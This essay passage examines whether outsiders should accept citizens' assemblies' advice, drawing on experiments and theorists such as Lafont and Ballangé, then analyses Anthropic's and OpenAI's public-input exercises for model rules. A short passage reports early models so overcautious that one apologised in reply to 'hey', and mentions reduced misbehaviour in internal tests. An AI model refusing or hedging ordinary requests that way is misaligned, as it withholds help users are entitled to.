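Van Dijk and Lefevere argue that consulting people raises their expectations. They cite an experiment by the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse, in which a decision-maker split $20 with a participant and kept $17 for himself. Participants thought him less fair if they had been allowed to speak beforehand. Being asked for their opinion apparently made the poor offer more insulting.

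This explains the Belgian result well enough, but Irish respondents should have felt the same frustration. The fact that they had all lost doesn't explain the difference. In Belgium, ignoring the mini-public seemed to reduce acceptance most among people who disliked the policies the government chose, so a study of losers alone should show a stronger backlash.

The two stories differed in other ways. The Belgian articles described a government that had set up the mini-public itself and then replaced its choices, which makes it easy to see whom to blame. The Irish account described parliament making a yes-or-no decision, in a country where people had already seen some assembly recommendations become law and others fail. Either difference could have affected how people reacted, but neither experiment varied these features.

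Partial adoption also reduced support in Belgium. When the government adopted one of the two recommendations, ratings out of 10 were a quarter to half a point lower than when it decided alone. Van Dijk and Lefevere treat this result as exploratory because they had not predicted it.

If the result holds up, it matters a great deal, because partial adoption is very common. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite figures on 55 mini-publics from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Governments implemented all the recommendations in about four in ten cases, some in about five in ten, and none in about one in ten. In a Spanish study of 39 participatory processes of various kinds, the authorities implemented some of the proposals in eight in ten cases and all of them in one in ten. AI developers also choose which public suggestions to adopt.

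But a government that adopts one recommendation out of two may look worse than one that adopts 60 out of 80, even though the second has rejected far more. Outsiders are also unlikely to keep count. They may judge the government by the one or two recommendations that the media cover, and we can't tell from these experiments how they would react if a government adopted only some of a long list.

### The French government and the Convention's proposals

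The Citizens' Convention for Climate is a real case of a government rejecting much of what it asked for. President Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter". By a count published in June 2021, which Germann and colleagues cite, the government rejected 53% of them and watered down or otherwise changed another 37%. That leaves about one in ten that it accepted as they were. (The count gives a minor proposal the same weight as a major one, so it doesn't tell us how much of the Convention's overall plan survived.)

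Fabre and colleagues found growing criticism of the Convention as a show across their two surveys, which may be a sign of the backlash we would expect from the Belgian experiment. Most of the proposals they tested were popular, so many outsiders lost along with the members.

But we can't tell how much of the criticism the government's response caused, because we can't compare France with a similar country where the government adopted the proposals or never held a Convention. People who already disliked Macron may have believed from the start that the Convention was for show and become more vocal. The second survey also took place in autumn 2020, months before the final count, so it may have missed much of the reaction.

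### Losing a real vote

In *The Winner Takes It All* (2018), Marien and Kern studied how people reacted to losing a real local referendum in a Belgian neighbourhood. They surveyed residents before and after the vote, along with residents of a similar neighbourhood that had no referendum. In all, 1,049 people answered both times. They then compared the change in political support, including trust in the local authorities, between the two neighbourhoods. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally, such as national news.

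Support rose where the referendum took place, but only because the winners became more positive. Neither taking part nor thinking the procedure was fair explained the increase. This seems to contradict the Irish experiment, in which a referendum considerably improved losers' opinions.

Both results could be right, because the studies made different comparisons. Irish losers were more positive about a referendum than other losers were about a decision by parliament. In the Belgian neighbourhood, nobody lost to a council decision, so we don't know how the losers would have felt if the council had imposed the same result. Marien and Kern found no significant fall in the losers' support, even though the issue was contentious. If a council decision would have reduced that support, the referendum prevented a fall.

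The vote was also an unusually favourable case. The city held it in response to protests against a planned decision, and residents helped draft the options on the ballot. People may be less willing to accept losing a referendum that they had no part in bringing about.

Losing can also reduce people's support for the procedure itself. *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, a 2020 study of real referendums, reports that winners and losers differ in their support for referendums afterwards. Someone who approves of a procedure in a survey experiment, where losing has no real consequences, may stop approving of it after losing something that matters.

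### What invented decisions leave out

Many respondents in these experiments may not have noticed that they lost. In Ireland, 40% couldn't correctly recall the final decision a few minutes after reading it, and 22% couldn't recall whether a mini-public had taken part. Germann and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at the roughly 40% who remembered everything, which is reassuring. But people who forget a defeat that quickly can't have minded it much, so we can learn little from their acceptance about how they would react to paying higher taxes for a policy they opposed.

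Experimenters also tell respondents whether the government followed the advice, and respondents have little reason to doubt it. In real life, people would argue about this. A real government would probably say that it had adopted the spirit of the recommendations, while its opponents called the whole exercise a sham.

Losers may not believe the government's account of its decision. *Responsiveness beyond policy satisfaction* (Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson, 2017) combined a survey experiment with a study of a real policy decision. Politicians who listened and explained themselves got a better reaction than those who simply followed majority opinion, but only when people were convinced that the politicians had paid attention to their views. Losers found this hard to accept. A good explanation might therefore soften the reaction to a rejected recommendation, but it is likely to work least well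 on the losers, who most need convincing. Neither the Irish nor the Belgian experiment tested explanations.

Finally, each respondent judged a single decision. Germann and colleagues warn that repeatedly overruling mini-publics could produce a backlash, which their experiment could not have detected.

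## Should outsiders rely on the participants' verdict?

Surveys can show whether outsiders accept a mini-public's advice, but not whether they have good reason to. For more than twenty years, political theorists have argued about what outsiders ought to believe, but with governments in mind rather than AI developers.

The problem comes from deliberative democracy's demanding idea of legitimacy. Its theorists hold that political decisions should come from public reasoning and not just from counting votes. In the theory's classic form, a decision is legitimate only if everyone subject to it can take part in genuine discussion and agree to the result. Parkinson (2003), in *Legitimacy problems in deliberative democracy*, pointed out that this is hardly possible in a complex society, so the theory seems unable to produce legitimate decisions by its own standard. In his thesis, *The legitimation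 of deliberative democracy*, he asks how the results of a discussion can be legitimate for people who weren't there, when outsiders will always greatly outnumber insiders. He adds that some people would choose not to take part even if they could.

Parkinson tentatively answered that outsiders could accept the result if the participants represented them. Members of parliament can claim to represent the public because voters chose them and can remove them. Voters have no such control over a mini-public, so its members need another basis for claiming to speak for outsiders, most obviously that they resemble the public.

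### Lafont's argument

Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that resemblance isn't enough. Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, objects to giving mini-publics the power to make binding decisions. She also objects to outsiders voting for a proposal in a referendum simply because a mini-public recommended it. The argument has five steps:

1. Organisers choose the members by lot, so at the start their opinions mirror those of the public.
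2. The members then study and discuss the issue, and many of them change their minds. This is the point of the exercise, because an ordinary opinion poll could have collected their original opinions.
3. Their conclusions may therefore no longer be the public's. Lafont takes from Parkinson the observation that the members have become more like experts than ordinary citizens.
4. Outsiders have not gone through the reasons that changed the members' minds, and they can't hold the members to account.
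5. An outsider who accepts the result just because the members reached it is therefore deferring blindly, which Lafont considers incompatible with self-government.

Members of a mini-public can change their opinions sharply. *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, by Lafont, mentions one on privatising Japan's pension system in which members' support fell from 69% to 35%. James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed this kind of mini-public, would say that the second figure shows what the public would think if it were well informed. Lafont replies that a democracy has to be governed by its actual people, not by a better-informed version of them.

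Defenders of mini-publics could say instead that outsiders should follow the members because the members make better decisions. But then it's unclear why the members should resemble the public. Specialists might decide better still, and organisers might improve the group by adding foreigners or excluding people with a stake in the issue, as courts do with juries. Lafont also asks why we should hold elections if uninformed opinion doesn't deserve a hearing.

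This is a strong objection to the claim that a mini-public is both the voice of the people and wiser than the people. A defender could make the more modest claim that the members know more about the issue than the average voter and resemble the public more than politicians do. Lafont accepts that mini-publics are more representative than other political institutions. These qualities would be a good reason to prefer the members' advice to a lobbyist's, but a much weaker reason to let them decide.

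### When is deference blind?

People defer to others all the time, and Lafont has no objection to that in general. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, distinguishes three ways of doing it blindly:

| Kind of blindness | What the person lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | Any knowledge of the issue | Someone who knows nothing about pensions follows a party whose values they share |
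| Reflective | Any reason for following this person or group | Someone follows whoever spoke last |
| Political | Any reason to expect decisions that fit their own values | Someone chooses a candidate by tossing a coin |

Only political blindness matters for Lafont's argument. It is fine to follow a party you know and agree with, even if you know little about pensions. But if you follow a panel because its members are cleverer than you, you are still politically blind, because clever people may not want what you want.

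Lafont argues that outsiders have no more reason to think that the majority of a mini-public shares their values than that the minority does. This seems too strong. Suppose that a group of 100 people mirrored the public at the start, and that 65 of them ended up favouring a proposal. An outsider who has no idea which side they would have taken can reasonably put their own chance of joining the majority at about 65%, which is weak guidance but better than even odds.

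Lafont accepts a similar argument elsewhere. The philosopher Robert Goodin imagined a citizen who defers to majority votes because of a mathematical proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives people their way as often as possible. Lafont agrees that this citizen isn't deferring blindly, because the citizen's aim is to have their own beliefs and values enacted. An outsider who follows a representative mini-public for the same reason doesn't seem to be deferring blindly either.

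But the 65% estimate is only useful to people who know nothing relevant about themselves. A devout Catholic outside an assembly on abortion should care much more about how the devout Catholics inside it voted than about the overall result. In the Japanese case, at least 34 of every 69 initial supporters must have stopped supporting privatisation, so an outside supporter who resembled them had roughly an even chance, or better, of changing their mind too. Organisers could help outsiders a lot by publishing how members' opinions changed, broken down by their starting views, although in an assembly of 100 some of these groups would be very small.

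Lafont also has a deeper objection, which applies whatever the percentages are. To make a decision your own, you need to know the reasons behind it so that you can fit it into the rest of what you believe. Suppose a mini-public concludes that editing the genes of human embryos is permissible. Its reason may be that the technique is harmless, or that the benefits to many people justify the risks to a few. Anyone who accepts the second reason may also have to change their mind about other policies. Outsiders who know only the verdict can obey it, but they can't tell what else it commits them to.

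Lafont argues that people owe one another such reasons because laws are coercive, unlike a chatbot's rules. She thinks people who lose a dispute about basic rights should be able to contest the decision, for example in court, and get a reasoned answer they can use when they next try to change it. She doesn't require everyone to agree in the end.

### Mini-publics as sources of information

The political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren argued in 2012 that citizens have too little time to form a considered opinion on every public issue, so they have to choose which issues to study and whom to trust on the rest. MacKenzie and Warren suggested that people could trust a mini-public on issues they don't follow, if they have good reason to believe that it is competent, reasonably open and on the public's side.

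Warren and Gastil (2015) argue in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?* that to trust someone on a matter is to judge that the person is competent and that their interests match yours. People can therefore trust well or badly, and institutions can make the judgement easier. Licensing gives patients some evidence of a doctor's competence, and rules on conflicts of interest give people some reason to believe that a judge is impartial.

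Voters have much less help of this kind when they want reliable guidance on a political dispute. Warren and Gastil think that mini-publics could provide that guidance, and that the British Columbia assembly on electoral reform and Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review appear to have done so. But mini-publics need support too, because outsiders usually have to find out for themselves whether an assembly was well run, whereas they can trust a doctor without investigating medical schools.

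Lafont welcomes mini-publics that give voters the most important facts and arguments and leave them to decide. She notes that newspapers also inform the public without everyone having to write them. But she objects to voters skipping the arguments and copying the verdict. She imagines a proposal that wins 80% of the vote instead of 65% because people with no opinion of their own followed a mini-public. The result would greatly exaggerate how many people had been convinced and make it harder for opponents to go on fighting the policy.

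For that to happen, about 43% of voters would have to follow the mini-public, assuming the others split 65 to 35. This is unlikely while so few people know anything about most assemblies. In a closer vote, with everyone else split 48 to 52, followers making up just 4% of voters could reverse the result. But Már and Gastil's experiments showed no clear sign of such copying, since a panel's statement did not noticeably influence trusting voters more than others.

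The practical disagreement is narrower than it looks. Two other critics of Lafont, André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg, suggest that people can safely follow a mini-public that agrees with them, but should look into its arguments if they are undecided, if it contradicts them, or if its members were almost evenly split. Lafont agrees with all of this and says none of it is blind deference. The remaining dispute is about voters who have no opinion and won't read anything.

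Lafont also wants mini-publics to prompt public debate rather than settle it. If a representative group adopts a minority's view after studying the evidence, the minority can cite this to press everyone else to reconsider. She contrasts this with the philosopher Philip Pettit's proposal to put sentencing under a commission that includes ordinary citizens. Pettit worries that politicians will exploit public anger after a horrific crime to demand harsher sentences that do no good. Lafont replies that informing only the commission leaves everyone else as easy to inflame as before. She thinks most Europeans' settled objection to the death penalty protects them from such campaigns better than any commission could.

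### Similarity as a bond

Pow and colleagues designed their Northern Ireland survey partly as an answer to Lafont. Elections let voters authorise and punish their representatives. Pow and colleagues argue that a lottery creates a different bond, based on feeling, because outsiders see people like themselves in the room and know they could have been chosen. On this view, members still resemble outsiders after changing their minds, because outsiders would have responded to the evidence in much the same way. Pow and colleagues also call this bond a form of control, since only outsiders can decide how attached they feel to the members.

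Lafont first responds that opinion surveys can't settle whether people ought to defer, and she is clearly right. She also asks in what respect the members are supposed to be similar. The respondents wanted the members to include both unionists and nationalists, so they evidently didn't want every member to be like them. In a divided society, no group can think like everybody, and Lafont warns that those who claim to speak as "the people" usually count the majority as the people and leave out those who disagree.

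Calling a feeling a form of control is also unconvincing. Outsiders may feel close to members whom the organisers have misled, or whose report the government has already decided to ignore. That feeling gives outsiders no power to do anything about either problem.

Similarity does give outsiders some reason to trust the members' motives. Lafont finds it plausible that ordinary citizens are less likely than politicians or lobbyists to have hidden agendas or conflicts of interest. This trust does not require outsiders to assume that they would have reached the same conclusions as the members.

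### Trust that depends on openness

In *Should Citizens Trust their Randomly Selected Peers?*, Ballangé (2024) defends trust in mini-publics only under certain conditions. In her hypothetical referendum on pensions, a randomly selected panel announces that raising the retirement age is more reasonable than taxing excess profits. We know that the panel's members are people like us, but we don't know who chose the experts or how the organisers presented the issue.

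Ballangé thinks it would be a mistake to trust the panel on the grounds that its members are like us, that mini-publics are good in general, or that democracy works better when people trust one another. The benefits of trusting a panel aren't evidence that it deserves trust, just as an atheist who hears that religion would make him happier learns nothing about whether God exists.

She would make trust depend on whether the public can follow the deliberations throughout and whether the members can justify their conclusions to people who weren't there. Organisers should publish who paid for the process, who ran the lottery and how, who picked the topic and the experts, how the facilitators worked and how the members voted. The members should also write down their reasons, and the organisers should publish them unedited. Ideally, the public would comment before the mini-public meets, and then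 respond to its recommendations or vote on them.

Lafont anticipated part of this answer, arguing that outsiders who have checked the reasons and agree with them are trusting themselves rather than the mini-public. Another difficulty is practical, since anyone with time to read all this material has little need for a mini-public to do it for them.

But not everyone has to read it. If journalists, academics and the groups that lost have full access and find nothing seriously wrong, other people have a good reason to trust the process. This only works if the critics actually look and the public hears what they found. (The experiments in which descriptions of a procedure barely affected trust don't count against Ballangé, since her claim is about when trust is justified, not about what produces it.)

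### How much do high ratings prove?

Outsiders might save effort by asking the participants, who saw the whole process from the inside. If almost all of them say it was fair, that is some evidence that it was. This evidence is weaker the more often participants in a flawed process would say the same.

Bayes' rule tells us how much to change our minds. If a process is either sound or flawed, the probability that it is sound, given that its members rated it highly, is

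P(sound | high) = P(high | sound) × P(sound) ÷ [P(high | sound) × P(sound) + P(high | flawed) × P(flawed)]

P(sound) is our estimate, before seeing the ratings, of how likely the process is to be sound, and P(high | flawed) is the share of flawed processes that get high ratings.

In an invented example, 100 assemblies are sound and 100 are flawed, so an outsider starts with 50% confidence that any one of them is sound. Participants give high ratings to 90 of the sound assemblies and 80 of the flawed ones. Of the 170 with high ratings, 90 are sound, so a high rating should raise the outsider's confidence only from 50% to 53%. If only 30 of the flawed assemblies got high ratings, 90 of the 120 with high ratings would be sound, and confidence would rise to 75%.

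A more sceptical outsider, who starts at 20%, would reach only 22% in the first case and 43% in the second. Two people can therefore see the same ratings, reason correctly and still disagree about whether to trust the assembly.

Low ratings can be more informative than high ones. In the first case, 10 sound and 20 flawed assemblies get low ratings, so a low rating should reduce confidence that an assembly is sound from 50% to 33%. An organiser who publishes only high ratings is withholding the more informative results.

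Agreement among all hundred members also doesn't help much. Their ratings, though individually weak evidence, would add up to strong evidence if they were independent. But the members read the same briefing and heard the same experts, so an omission that misled one of them probably misled most of the others.

None of the studies discussed so far measured how often flawed processes get high ratings, so we can't say which of the two cases is closer to the truth. The members' initial enthusiasm and wish to please the organisers would raise ratings whether or not the process was sound, so the ratings are less informative.

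### What participants may not see

Members are well placed to judge some things, such as whether the facilitator let them speak, but much worse placed to notice what the organisers left out. Ballangé describes a 2007 mini-public, *Tomorrow's Europe*, that considered how to pay for pensions. Its members rated four proposals: letting in more immigrant workers, making it more attractive to work longer, raising the retirement age and encouraging people to have more children. They liked the second one best. No proposal involved taxing the wealthiest, so we can't tell whether the members would have preferred that. They could have discussed the four proposals fairly without noticing the gap.

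Missing experts are a similar problem. Members can judge whether the speakers they heard were clear and whether those speakers disagreed with one another, but they can't tell what an uninvited expert would have said.

How members were selected is even harder for participants to see. The organisers of the European Citizens' Panels of 2021–22 hired a company to recruit people at random, but several of the French members had signed up through a consumer website, which advertised the panels as a chance to share their opinion and travel. Ballangé thinks such cases were marginal, but someone sitting next to one of them would have had no reason to suspect that they hadn't been recruited at random.

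Members do notice some faults. In interviews with 31 members of the European panels, at least five complained that the panels were unrepresentative, and one wanted fewer people who were already pro-Europe. Another member told Ballangé that he and his colleagues had received no basic information about the rule of law before discussing it, and that many would therefore follow the majority. Complaints like these deserve attention even when the average rating is high, because outsiders can check them.

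Finally, members who fill in a survey on the last day can't know what will happen to their advice. Jacquet and Van der Does (2020), in *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, reviewed 131 publications on how mini-publics affect policy. An Austrian panel sent its recommendations to parliament, but no debate or bill followed, and nobody mentioned the panel after its closing ceremony. In Alberta, Canada, a local panel's report got almost no media attention, but the council considered it carefully.

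Even when a government does what a mini-public recommended, the mini-public may not have influenced the decision. Canadian energy policy matched the conclusions of one mini-public, but a closer study found that bargaining between politicians and interest groups had produced the policy. Members who see their proposals become law may sincerely but wrongly believe that they made the difference, and outsiders who rely on their account would make the same mistake.

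### Evidence that would tell sound from flawed

Participants' ratings are more useful as evidence if a flawed process would be unlikely to produce them. Organisers can make the ratings more useful by asking about specific things that members saw for themselves, and by separately reporting the answers of those who voted against the recommendations. They could also show members the options and experts that critics say were missing, then ask them again whether the process was balanced.

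Other flaws call for evidence from outside the room:

| Possible flaw | Can participants judge it? | What would help outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitators favoured one side | Yes, in their own groups | Recordings, and ratings from members on the losing side |
| The lottery was not random | Hardly at all | An independent audit of the invitations and the draw |
| The organisers left out important options | Only if they already know of them | A record of who chose the options, and objections collected from all sides beforehand |
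| The experts were one-sided | Only partly | A list of the experts considered and rejected, reviewed by specialists who disagree with one another |
| The government had already decided | Rarely | Dated policy drafts, and a reasoned reply to each recommendation |

An audit could be far more informative than the ratings. To continue the invented example, suppose 80% of sound processes pass an independent audit and only 20% of flawed ones do. A pass would raise an outsider's confidence that a process is sound from 50% to 80%. High ratings of the less informative kind would then raise it only to 82%, assuming the audit and the ratings are independent.

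A more expensive test would be to hold two assemblies on the same question, with different organisers and experts. If both reached the same conclusion, it would be much harder to attribute that conclusion to the framing. If they disagreed, outsiders would know not to rely too heavily on either.

### When doubt is unreasonable

People who know nothing about an assembly can reasonably withhold trust. Ballangé treats doubt as the normal starting point for citizens of a democracy, and organisers should expect to have to earn trust. But anyone who says an assembly was rigged is making a factual claim, and needs evidence just as much as someone who vouches for the lottery.

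Doubt becomes unreasonable when nothing could reduce it. A sceptic might say that a failed audit would prove the lottery was crooked, and that a passed audit would prove the auditors were complicit. This violates Bayes' rule. If failing the audit would make the sceptic more suspicious, passing it must make them less suspicious, though perhaps only slightly if they have little faith in auditors.

It's also unreasonable to hold mini-publics to a standard we apply to nobody else. Someone who dismisses an assembly because it has slightly too many graduates, but accepts the advice of a parliamentary committee whose members are almost all graduates, must have some other objection. The same goes for people who approve of assemblies only when they agree with the result. A surprising recommendation can be a reason to check how the members reached it, but disliking it isn't by itself evidence of a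 flaw.

The Californians who trusted a panel less after learning that it had heard from campaigners on both sides are a harder case, because they had read only a short description. Outsiders who had seen both sides get equal time and the members question the campaigners closely would have much less excuse for still worrying about the campaigners' influence.

Evidence that a mini-public worked well will not satisfy every outsider, because some doubt its authority rather than its competence. Someone who agrees with Lafont can believe that an assembly was fairly chosen, well informed and probably right, and still deny that its verdict should settle the matter for people who took no part. Such a person isn't misinformed, and a better audit gives them no reason to change their mind.

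## How have AI developers gathered public input, and who judged it?

When AI developers have asked the public about values, they have mostly used online surveys, which people answer alone. Nearly all the evidence about these exercises comes from the organisations that ran them. Those organisations describe in detail how their staff turned answers into rules, but they report little about whether participants thought the process was legitimate, and even less about what outsiders thought.

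### One rule's path through Anthropic's 2023 exercise

Anthropic ran Collective Constitutional AI in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that promotes public input into AI. The organisers told the 1,002 US adults who took part that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an open-source platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Huang and colleagues required each person to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement, to reduce duplicates and nonsense.

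Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per person. Huang and colleagues put the average at 34, but that is the number of votes per statement. CIP alone moderated the statements, using criteria set in advance, and kept 275.

Three of these asked for AI to be "accessible", "flexible" or "understanding" towards people with disabilities. None of the researchers' 21 opening statements mentioned disability, so the idea came from the participants.

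To get into the constitution, a statement needed support from people who otherwise disagreed. Polis sorts participants into groups according to how they vote, and in this case it found two. A statement's score, called its group-aware consensus, is the share of one group that agrees multiplied by the share of the other:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose group A contains three quarters of the participants, and 95% of group A but only 40% of group B agree with a statement. Overall, 81% of people agree, but the score is only 0.38 (0.95 × 0.40). If 86% of each group agreed, the score would be 0.74. The method protects a minority from rules it dislikes, but it also drops some rules that most people want.

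The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95. This put the cut-off at 0.723, and more than half of the statements fell below it. The engineering reason was sensible, since they knew a constitution of about that length worked in training, but it meant that the length of a document written by Anthropic's staff determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

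The disability statements passed, and the researchers merged them into one rule that the model should prefer the answer "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities".

In Constitutional AI, a rule has little effect on the model unless some of the training prompts involve the issue it covers. The researchers reused the prompts from Anthropic's own constitution. Huang and colleagues later called this "likely a mistake" because some of the public's rules may not have been relevant to those prompts. A rule that participants overwhelmingly agreed on could therefore have had little influence on the model.

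Other rules came more from the researchers. At least seven of the 21 opening statements seem to have entered the public constitution, either alone or merged with participants' statements. One of them, on respecting human rights, was based on Anthropic's constitution. When Huang and colleagues announced the results, they listed it as an example of a public principle that resembled one of Anthropic's.

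The researchers estimate that the two constitutions share about half of their ideas, and some of this overlap comes from the opening statements, which they wrote. Participants voted for those statements and might have suggested something similar anyway, but their votes show only that they approved of these values, not that they arrived at them independently. The researchers even wrote the two statements that the announcement gives as examples of public disagreement, on whether AI should put the common good or individual liberty first.

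### The researchers' choices

Huang and colleagues published their data and a list of their judgement calls, so critics can check much of what they did. Ballangé asks for this kind of openness from mini-publics. The table shows some of the main judgement calls.

| Choice | What the researchers did | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask | Recruited a sample matched to US adults | Advertised on social media, or asked groups such as Black in AI |
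| Which platform to use | Chose Polis, partly because they had worked with its team | Used All Our Ideas, for which they had built a prototype |
| How many rules to keep | Matched the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution | Kept every statement and given popular ones more weight |
| What to do with repeated ideas | Merged them | Kept them, which might have reflected majority opinion better |
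| How to word the rules | Rewrote each one as an instruction for choosing between answers | Put each statement unchanged into a standard template |
| How to settle conflicts between rules | Left this to the model | Asked people which rule should come first |

To pass the screening for familiarity with AI, people had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read a news article about it in the past four months. Huang and colleagues assumed that this would not bias the sample too much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But many people who have heard of a product have not recently read about it or discussed it, so the screening may well have excluded most of the population.

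One late adjustment probably changed the model's behaviour more than any single rule did. The first models the researchers trained, on both constitutions, were so cautious about harm that one answered "hey" by apologising for its earlier responses. The researchers fixed this by giving the harmlessness training data less weight. This was clearly an improvement, but it also changed how the model balanced helpfulness against caution, a question of values that participants never saw.

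### Did the public's rules change the model?

To test the effect of the public constitution, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public model was about as capable as the standard one, scoring 72.3% versus 72.4% on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6% versus 85.2% on school mathematics.

Paid raters also talked to both models and chose the answers they preferred. They found the models equally helpful. On harmlessness, the standard model came out 22 points ahead on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, which means that raters would prefer it about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just statistically significant, while their earlier announcement reported no significant difference. (Their table also labels the score "harmfulness", so even the direction is a little uncertain.)

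The clearest difference was in social bias. The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard test, and the improvement for disability was among the largest. Huang and colleagues suggest that the participants' emphasis on accessibility may explain the improvement for disability. That may be right, but a rule on disability can't explain why bias about physical appearance also fell sharply. The test uses questions that don't contain enough information to answer, so a model more reluctant to give opinions could also appear less biased.

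The public model was more reluctant than the standard model to give its opinion on political questions. As a result, its answers to opinion polls resembled those of Americans slightly less, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. Consulting a representative sample of Americans made the model less representative of their opinions because they had asked for an impartial chatbot.

The public model was more forthcoming on factual controversies. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. Two of the researchers wrote such prompts after reading both constitutions, to bring out differences between the models, so we can't tell from these examples how often ordinary users would notice a difference.

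### The public's part in Claude's constitution today

The public model was for research only, but in March 2024 Anthropic added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models and credited this research. It was a single addition to a list Anthropic's staff had written, and Anthropic replaced the whole list in January 2026.

While writing the current constitution, Anthropic sought feedback from outside experts and from earlier Claude models. It expects to consult experts in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology on future versions. The announcement mentions no public vote or survey.

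Anthropic has since consulted more widely, though still by invitation. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026) describes meetings with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these conversations "might inform" the constitution.

One of them has already led to an experiment. Scholars of character formation had discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience, so Anthropic gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. With the tool, Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests, although Anthropic can't yet tell whether the reminder itself helped or just the pause to use the tool. Outsiders' ideas can evidently affect how Claude works, but Anthropic chose whom to invite and which ideas to try. Religious scholars also can't represent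 the public as a random sample might.

Anthropic has also heard from far more people than any citizens' assembly could hold. According to its *Societal Impacts*, nearly 81,000 Claude users took part in a study of how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it. They came from 159 countries, according to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). The team behind the study says it uses its research to change Claude's behaviour.

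That describes the team's work in general terms and doesn't identify any rule that changed because users asked for it. People who avoid Claude also had no part in the study, although Claude may still affect them, for example if their employer uses it. By Anthropic's account, then, public input has at most an indirect influence on the current constitution, and staff decide what goes into it.

### OpenAI's survey and the Model Spec

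OpenAI began gathering public input with pilot studies. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), which announced a major revision, it said that about 1,000 people had reviewed the model's behaviour and proposed rules, and that their comments had "directly informed some modifications". It also acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

The larger exercise, the survey in 19 countries, followed in August 2025. About a third of the participants lived in the US. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranking four answers to each and explaining their choices. A model had written three of the answers to represent different opinions, and the fourth came from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

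OpenAI reports that people agreed with the Model Spec about 80% of the time. It had people rank answers, had its model GPT-5 Thinking read the Spec and rank the same answers, and then compared the two sets of rankings. The 80% therefore measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, since OpenAI never asked people about the document itself.

This matters because the Spec is often vague. As an example, OpenAI cites a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which could support quite different rankings. GPT-5 Thinking had also learned from data on human preferences, so it might have agreed with people whatever document it was reading. One check would be to have the model rank the answers without the Spec. If its agreement with participants stayed near 80%, we could infer almost nothing about the Spec from that figure.

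Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The researchers turned these disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a model suggested changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read participants' answers and suggested changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them.

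The automated method can handle many more answers, but it missed some of what the human researcher inferred. In one conversation, only the human researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. Neither approach can show what participants would say about the general rule, because they had commented only on particular answers.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary by a company that sells access to AI models, sets out what happened to the main proposals:

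| What the proposal concerned | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" | Adopted: the Spec now clearly allows it on any political topic | The old wording was ambiguous |
| Political content tailored to particular audiences | Declined, despite substantial support | It could allow political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed, although participants supported it | It needed more research and product development |

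OpenAI therefore adopted a clarification and held back on the two larger changes. This fits its stated approach, in which proposals are less likely to succeed when they would change rules with more authority. Reviewers also considered safety policy, product changes already under way and practical limits on what the model can do.

OpenAI had a good reason to decline tailored political content. A single persuasive message may look harmless to someone ranking four answers, but a million such messages, each written for a different voter, could do serious damage. Participants had no chance to consider this risk because they judged each prompt separately. That is also a reason to go back to them. OpenAI could have explained the risk and asked whether they still wanted the change. We would then know whether it had overruled their considered opinion or only their first reaction.

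### What CoVal adds

In January 2026, OpenAI released a dataset showing why participants had preferred some answers to others. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants in the 2025 survey had also rated criteria for a good answer, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Each person saw six criteria for every prompt and could add more. After the researchers removed unclear or irrelevant criteria, about 15,000 remained for 986 prompts.

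Participants couldn't vote on one another's suggestions, as they can on Polis, so each suggestion was rated only by the person who wrote it. To score a model's answer, Hitzig and colleagues multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average counts for 10 (5 × 2), the same as a suggestion that its writer rated 10 and nobody else saw. This gives one person with a strong preference a lot of influence, though the researchers don't claim that their formula is the best one.

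The dataset comes in a full version and a short one. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version contains both a request to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it and a request to include the Islamic context. The short version keeps at most four popular criteria that are compatible with one another, and for this question it contains neither request. A developer who trained a model only on the short version would not see this disagreement. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants.

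They then tested whether the criteria could predict people's preferences for new answers. For 140 of the prompts, 685 of the original participants and 297 new people ranked three answers each. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's average ranking better, ordering about three quarters of pairs correctly. The criteria therefore predict the group's overall preferences fairly well, but any one person's only weakly.

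The 297 new people are the closest thing to outsiders in OpenAI's research, since they had no part in writing the criteria. But they judged answers, and someone can like an answer without thinking that a thousand strangers, or OpenAI, had any right to choose the criteria behind it.

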